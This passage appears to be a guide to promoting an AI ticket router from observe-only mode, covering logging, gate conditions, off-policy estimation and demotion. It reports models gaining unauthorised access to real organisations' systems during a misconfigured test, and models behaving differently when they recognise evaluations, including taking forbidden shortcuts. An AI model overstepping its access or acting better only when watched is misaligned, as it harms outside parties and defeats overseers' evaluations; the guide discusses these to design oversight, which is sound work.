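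The shop decides on each class of request separately. A request's class is the topic the customer picks in the contact form, such as "delivery" or "account", so the shop knows the class before the router runs. But customers sometimes pick the wrong topic, so the gate has to check for urgent requests in every class.

### What the log has to contain

A customer picks "delivery" and writes that her parcel went to an address she has never seen, and that she can no longer sign in. Someone has probably taken over her account. The log entry looks like this:

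| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Her message, the form topic, and the account details the router read at that moment |
| Router's choice | A person |
| Alternatives and confidence | Person 0.62, delivery agent 0.27, accounts agent 0.09, billing agent 0.02 |
| Versions | The router's model, instructions and code, and the versions of all three specialist agents |
| Actual route | Delivery agent, which passed the request to a person 40 minutes later |
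| Probability of the actual route | 1, because the dispatcher's choice always takes effect in observe-only mode |
| Outcome | The fraud team confirmed the theft and closed the request after three hours |

The log should store the account details rather than a link to the customer record, because another program may update that record an hour later. It should also record the router's choice separately from the actual route. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that learns which option to pick, such as which story to put at the top of the MSN news page. Editors sometimes overrode its choice, and systems like this often log only the override. To test the damage, the researchers overrode 10% of the choices in their training data from MSN, and the performance they estimated from that data was off by a factor of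 three.

The shop waits seven days before scoring a request and counts any request still open then as unresolved. Scoring requests as soon as they closed would give an unfair advantage to routes that close them quickly. When Agarwal and colleagues moved the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the others, the estimated performance was 1.3 times the performance on later data.

### Keeping the router's choices from taking effect

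In observe-only mode, something outside the router has to prevent it from acting. Telling the router not to act isn't enough, because it may still be able to.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. The instructions for some tests stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems, at first treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old test runs, and says that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped.

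A product's cautious mode may also cover fewer actions than operators expect. Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the agent in review mode waits for approval before changing Azure infrastructure, but it can still send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources. Operators have to restrict those tools separately. A new agent starts in review mode, but its incident plans and scheduled tasks default to autonomous mode, so an operator who checks only the main setting could miss them.

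Kubernaut, a tool that uses AI to repair faults in clusters of servers, has a stricter dry-run mode. It stops the process after the AI picks a repair, before the software creates the objects needed to start the repair or request approval for it.

Besides assigning requests, the shop's router could email a customer, add a tag that triggers a refund, or ask the billing agent whether it can handle a request, which could prompt that agent to start work. The shop therefore gives the router a login that can only read requests and write to one log, which dispatchers can't see. Every day an engineer submits a few made-up requests and checks the ticketing system, the mail server and the specialist agents for any sign that the router acted on them.

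The shop doesn't tell the router that its choices have no effect. If the restrictions failed, a router that had been told everything was a simulation would be more dangerous than one that treated every request as real.

### The conditions

The router has to meet eight conditions for each class of request:

| Condition | Threshold | Minimum data | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right route | At least 90% | 400 judged requests | Support manager |
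| 2. Comparison with dispatchers | No more than 2 points less accurate | The same 400 requests | Support manager |
| 3. Urgent reports (hard) | None sent to a specialist agent | 300 urgent reports | Head of fraud |
| 4. Requests sent to a person | Between 5% and 25% | 1,000 requests | Staffing manager |
| 5. Effects outside the log (hard) | None | 14 daily checks | Platform engineer |
| 6. Complete log entries | At least 99% | 1,000 entries | Data engineer |
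| 7. Wrong routes that reviewers catch | At least 80% | 50 planted cases | Quality manager |
| 8. Return to dispatchers | Works within 15 minutes | 2 rehearsals | Operations manager |

Urgent reports are requests that a person needs to see at once, such as those showing signs of account theft. They are rare among delivery questions, so the shop takes real ones from its archive, leaving out any that the router's developers have used. The rehearsals for the eighth condition include finding the requests the router sent to the wrong place.

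The owner of each condition confirms the result and decides what to do about a failure. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends involving specialists and business owners in changes that give an agent more autonomy. It also warns against sending every small change to a heavyweight board or approving everything without real scrutiny. The shop made the head of fraud responsible for urgent reports because the support manager would save the most staff time and so has a reason to be lenient.

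The conditions stay separate, because in an average score complete log entries could make up for a missed account theft.

Each condition has one of four states:

- Out of date: the evidence comes from an earlier version of the router or a relevant specialist agent, or is more than 60 days old.
- Too little data: there are fewer cases than the minimum, or the 95% confidence interval includes values on both sides of the threshold.
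- Met: there are enough cases and the whole interval satisfies the threshold.
- Failed: there are enough cases and the whole interval misses the threshold.

For a hard condition, one violation by the current version is a failure, even if it happens on the third case out of 300.

After 20 days of collecting requests and another week of waiting for outcomes, the shop has these results:

| Condition | Delivery questions | State | Account problems | State |
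|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right route | 752 of 800 (92–95%) | Met | 368 of 400 (89–94%) | Too little data |
| 2. Comparison with dispatchers | +1 point (−1.0 to +3.0) | Met | +1 point (−2.2 to +4.2) | Too little data |
| 3. Urgent reports missed | 0 of 300 | Met | 4 of 310 | Failed |
| 4. Sent to a person | 12% | Met | 18% | Met |
| 5. Effects outside the log | 0 in 14 checks | Met | 0 in 14 checks | Met |
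| 6. Complete entries | 99.8% of 6,000 | Met | 99.8% of 1,200 | Met |
| 7. Planted errors caught | 46 of 50 | Met | 31 of 50 | Failed |
| 8. Return to dispatchers | 2 of 2 rehearsals | Met | 2 of 2, before the shop replaced the accounts agent | Out of date |

To compare the router with the dispatchers, reviewers judged both choices on the same requests. For delivery questions, both were right on 716 requests, only the router on 36, only the dispatcher on 28, and neither on 20. If $b$ is the number that only the router got right, $c$ the number that only the dispatcher got right, and $n$ the total, the difference in accuracy and its 95% interval are

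$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

With 36, 28 and 800, this gives 1 percentage point, plus or minus 2. The router could be slightly worse than the dispatchers but is unlikely to be two points worse, so it meets the condition.

The router meets all eight conditions for delivery questions, so the shop can start a limited release for them. On account problems, the router has almost the same accuracy and the same lead over the dispatchers, but it isn't close to ready.

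### What to do about each state

The right response depends on the cause as well as the state:

| State | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Enough cases will arrive within weeks | Wait |
| Too little data | Enough cases would take many months | Narrow the scope |
| Failed | The router's choices are wrong | Repair the router and collect new cases |
| Failed | The verdicts or log entries are unreliable | Repair the measurement |
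| Failed | A fixed rule can identify the requests that go wrong | Narrow the scope |
| Out of date | Something relevant has changed, or time has passed | Stay observe-only and repeat the test |
| Met | Other conditions are not met | Stay observe-only |

Someone has to read the failed cases to find the cause. For account problems, the shop starts with the reviewers, who caught only 62% of the planted errors. The router's real error rate is therefore probably nearer 13% than the 8% they reported. Waiting for more verdicts wouldn't help, because they would be just as unreliable.

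Suppose the shop finds that reviewers couldn't see whether customers managed to sign in afterwards. It adds this information to the review screen and asks the reviewers to judge the 400 stored requests again. The count of cases would restart if the shop changed the router, but it continues here because the router's choices are the same as before.

If a language model judged the routes instead, the shop would need to check the model's verdicts on the router's choices separately from its verdicts on the dispatchers' choices. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that a judge that overrates one system can reverse the ranking, and recommends testing for this with a limited set of trusted labels for each system.

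The fraud team confirmed the four missed account thefts, so poor reviewing doesn't explain them. All four customers wrote only that they couldn't sign in, and no router could have recognised a theft from that. But in each case someone had changed the account's email address in the previous week. The shop adds a fixed rule that sends customers whose email address changed recently to a person. It then tests the rule on other thefts, because it wrote the rule to fit these four.

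If the router is still 92% accurate under the repaired verdicts, it would need about 870 judged requests to meet the first condition. Reviewers judge 20 account problems a day, so that would take another three to four weeks. But a router that is 90.5% accurate would need about 13,000 judged requests, or nearly two years of reviews. The shop therefore sets a limit of 12 weeks. After that, the dispatchers keep the class unless the owner changes its scope or threshold in writing.

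### Estimating the outcomes of untaken routes

The shop now knows that the router usually picks an acceptable route for delivery questions, but not whether using it would get customers answers sooner. During the limited release, dispatchers still choose a route for every request. When the router's choice differs, a separate program picks at random which choice takes effect and logs the probability it used.

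The shop gives the router's choice a 50% chance on routine requests, but only a 10% chance on requests about expensive orders. After 1,000 disagreements, it has these results:

| Requests | Whose route took effect | Probability | Times used | Solved within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (400) | Router's | 0.5 | 200 | 180 |
| Routine (400) | Dispatcher's | 0.5 | 200 | 170 |
| Expensive orders (600) | Router's | 0.1 | 60 | 36 |
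| Expensive orders (600) | Dispatcher's | 0.9 | 540 | 378 |

The router's routes solved 216 of 260 requests (83%), and the dispatchers' routes solved 548 of 740 (74%). This comparison is unfair because most of the router's requests were routine, and routine requests are easier.

The shop can correct for this by dividing each observed outcome by the probability of the route that produced it. Agarwal and colleagues give the formula:

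$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]\; r_i}{p_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is the router the shop wants to evaluate, and $\pi(x_i)$ is its choice for request $x_i$. The actual route was $a_i$, which had probability $p_i$ of being chosen. The outcome $r_i$ is 1 if the request was solved within a day and 0 otherwise. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]$ is 1 if the router's choice matches the actual route and 0 otherwise. A success on a route with a 10% chance counts as ten, because for each request the shop sent that way, it sent on average nine similar ones elsewhere.

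$$\text{Router: } \frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{180}{0.5}+\frac{36}{0.1}\right) = 72\% \qquad \text{Dispatchers: } \frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{170}{0.5}+\frac{378}{0.9}\right) = 76\%$$

The ranking has reversed. The router did better on routine requests (90% against 85%) but worse on expensive orders (60% against 70%), which suggests narrowing its scope. The evidence is still weak, because the 95% interval for the router's 72% runs from about 60% to 84%. The interval is this wide largely because half of the estimate comes from only 36 successes, each counted as ten.

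Smaller probabilities make this worse. If the router's choice had a 1% chance on expensive orders, about six of the 600 requests would take its route, and one more success would raise the estimate by 10 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues' error bound implies that reducing the smallest probability from 10% to 1% requires about ten times as many requests for the same precision. If a route has no chance of taking effect, the formula can't estimate its outcomes. The shop's fixed rule always sends customers with a recently changed address to a person, so the release provides no evidence about how a specialist agent would handle them.

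Analysts can cap very large weights, or divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used both methods and set the cap at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of its weights. Both methods make the estimate steadier but introduce some bias. For instance, capping gives rare outcomes too little weight.

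It is better to avoid tiny probabilities by randomising only between plausible routes. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulated a service that chose from 10,000 items to recommend. When the random choices were concentrated on promising items, 1,000 observations were as informative as 100,000 spread evenly. The shop has only four routes, so it would gain much less, but it still has no reason to send delivery questions to the billing agent when neither the router nor the dispatcher would.

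The shop can use the same log to get an early estimate of how the next version of the router would perform, as long as the routes that version picks had some chance of taking effect when the log was recorded, so it doesn't have to run a separate release for every candidate.

The method works less well when a request passes through many agents, because the probabilities multiply. If each of five assignments has a 50% chance, the whole path has a 1 in 32 chance, so its outcome counts as 32 outcomes. Gonuguntla notes that over 50 steps, very little usable data would remain. The shop therefore randomises only the first assignment and treats everything afterwards as part of the outcome.

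The estimate also assumes that one request's route doesn't affect another's outcome. If the router sends more requests to people, their queue grows and everyone waits longer. A small release would barely lengthen the queue, so the shop increases the router's share in steps and checks waiting times at each one.

### Demotion and restarting the count

The router loses its authority over delivery questions if fewer than 85% of its last 200 judged choices are right. The shop set this threshold below the 90% required for promotion so that a router with accuracy near the cutoff doesn't repeatedly gain and lose authority. Operators call this gap hysteresis. A router that is right 94% of the time will almost never fall below 85% in 200 cases by chance.

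But demotion can be slow. If the router's accuracy suddenly drops from 94% to 80%, it typically takes about 136 new verdicts to bring the window's accuracy below 85%. Reviewers judge 40 delivery questions a day, so that takes three or four days, on top of the seven days the shop waits for outcomes. With 300 delivery questions a day under its control, the router would make over 400 extra mistakes in that time. So the shop also pauses the router if transfers between agents suddenly increase. A single missed urgent report returns the whole class to the dispatchers immediately.

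A busy week could make every route slower without the router getting worse. Agarwal and colleagues suggest rolling back a system when it falls too far behind an estimate of how the previous one would have performed on the same traffic. The shop can calculate this estimate from its randomised requests if it keeps randomising some requests after full promotion.

The switch back also has to work. AWS warns that teams that don't rehearse often discover missing permissions or mismatched versions during a real incident. In Kubernaut, changing the approval policy makes a type of repair require human approval again from the next cycle. In Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft says existing scheduled tasks keep their own modes, so an operator who lowers the agent's overall setting has to check the tasks too. The shop also has to keep enough trained dispatchers to take back 300 requests a day. After demotion,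 the router keeps logging its choices in observe-only mode so the shop can judge whether a fix to the router worked.

A new model restarts the count for every condition that depends on the router's choices, even if the provider presents the change as a minor improvement. AWS lists unnoticed updates by model providers among the common causes of declining quality. The shop asks its provider for a fixed version and logs which version produced each choice. A new specialist agent may change which route is right, so it restarts the accuracy conditions for the affected class, but not the count of complete log entries. Some changes have less obvious consequences. In Personalizer, a service that learned which content to show, changing certain settings erased the trained model, and Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* advised operators to plan such changes.

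Evidence can also go out of date even if the router doesn't change. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a system on one day of MSN news, it got 73% as many clicks the next day as a system trained on that day's data, and only 46% as many the day after. Support requests change much more slowly than news, but a new returns policy could immediately make last month's verdicts useless.

If every restart took 27 days and the shop changed models every two months, the router would spend nearly half its time in observe-only mode. The shop can shorten this by first running the new version on the 800 stored delivery questions. If it chooses the same route for 770 of them, reviewers need to judge only the other 30. Reusing stored questions works for a single assignment because the router's choice doesn't change the request. If the new version does well, the shop then collects 400 fresh verdicts, which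 takes about 17 days, including the wait for outcomes. The old version can keep working in the meantime if the provider still offers it.

### Does observed behaviour carry over?

Some changes appear only after the router is released. Dispatchers may notice and fix some problems before a specialist agent sees the request, and nobody does that once the router takes over. Customers may also learn which words get them to a person.

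A language model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of this in September 2025, when they tested whether models take covert actions. According to the summary in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models' reasoning about being evaluated can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. A model that does well in such a test may therefore behave worse in real use.

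Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether recognising one changes their behaviour. Models often don't behave differently; *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier research that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.

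Models can also do worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety evaluation and in similar real situations, and all six did better in the real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports differences of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. The real situations only roughly matched the tests, so the size of the gap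 is uncertain.

A later result suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut then fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison used only one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But the result is a good reason to check each new model rather than rely on its predecessor's results.

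Observe-only mode has an advantage here because it uses real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar approach, in which researchers replay past conversations with a new model. This gave estimates of how often the model thought it was being tested that were much closer to the rate in real traffic than those from traditional evaluations. The main difficulty was making tool responses realistic. The shop mostly avoids this because its router reads real account details and only has to return a choice. If the router also asked specialist agents whether they were free, it could tell from invented replies that its choices weren't taking effect.

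The archived urgent reports are still necessary. OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better for rare but severe risks, which may not appear in a sample of ordinary traffic.

The shop can also look for signs that the router treats some requests as tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often, in evaluations and in real use, a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The shop has a stronger safeguard during the limited release. Its program decides whose choice takes effect only after the router has chosen, so the router can't behave better on the requests where its choice takes effect if nothing reveals which ones they are.

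For this router, longer queues and the loss of the dispatchers' corrections are probably bigger risks than the router deliberately behaving differently during tests. Whether an agent can recognise a test matters more if it can issue refunds or change accounts, because it then has more ways to take a shortcut.

### The cost of waiting

Dispatchers spend about a minute on each request, so 300 delivery questions a day take five hours. Another four weeks in observe-only mode would take 140 hours of their time.

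Suppose instead that the gate promoted the router by mistake, and the router is right on only 80% of delivery questions, compared with 93% for the dispatchers. In a release covering 30 requests a day, it would make about four extra mistakes a day, or just over 40 before demotion 11 days later. If each mistake takes 20 minutes to fix, that is about 14 hours. For delivery questions, a long delay would therefore lose much more time than a small mistaken release. But the shop receives only 60 account problems a day, so waiting four more weeks would lose 28 hours, and one missed theft could easily do more harm than that.

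Product guides often give a waiting period instead of a sample size. Microsoft recommends reviewing Azure SRE Agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then allowing it to act alone in situations where people always approve. Kubernaut suggests a week of dry runs, then several weeks of approvals, before certain production repairs run automatically in the second or third month. These schedules give teams a date for the decision, but a team with thousands of cases a day may have enough evidence to decide sooner.

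Some gates are set too high to pass. In Personalizer's observe-only setting, called apprentice mode, the model learned to imitate an application's existing choices. Microsoft advised operators to put the model in charge once it matched those choices 60–80% of the time. Another Microsoft guide recommended a rolling average of 75–85%. The model could not outperform the application's choices until it had control, and a perfect match was unlikely, so an operator who insisted on 100% would probably never have put the model in charge. The low threshold was reasonable for choosing content, where a bad choice does little harm, but it would be reckless for cases involving stolen accounts.

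A gate can also be unreasonably strict even when each of its conditions is sensible. If a good router has a 95% chance of meeting each of eight conditions, and the results are independent, it has only a 66% chance of meeting all of them. The third condition is stricter still, because a router that misses one urgent report in 200 has a 22% chance of handling 300 without a miss.

The shop can judge how strict its gate is by applying it to the dispatchers. Suppose they missed two of the same 310 urgent reports about accounts, so they would fail as well. The head of fraud might still keep the condition, because a faulty router could repeat one mistake on every similar request before anyone noticed. But she would then be holding the router to a higher standard than the dispatchers meet, and customers whose requests the router would have handled better would be worse off.
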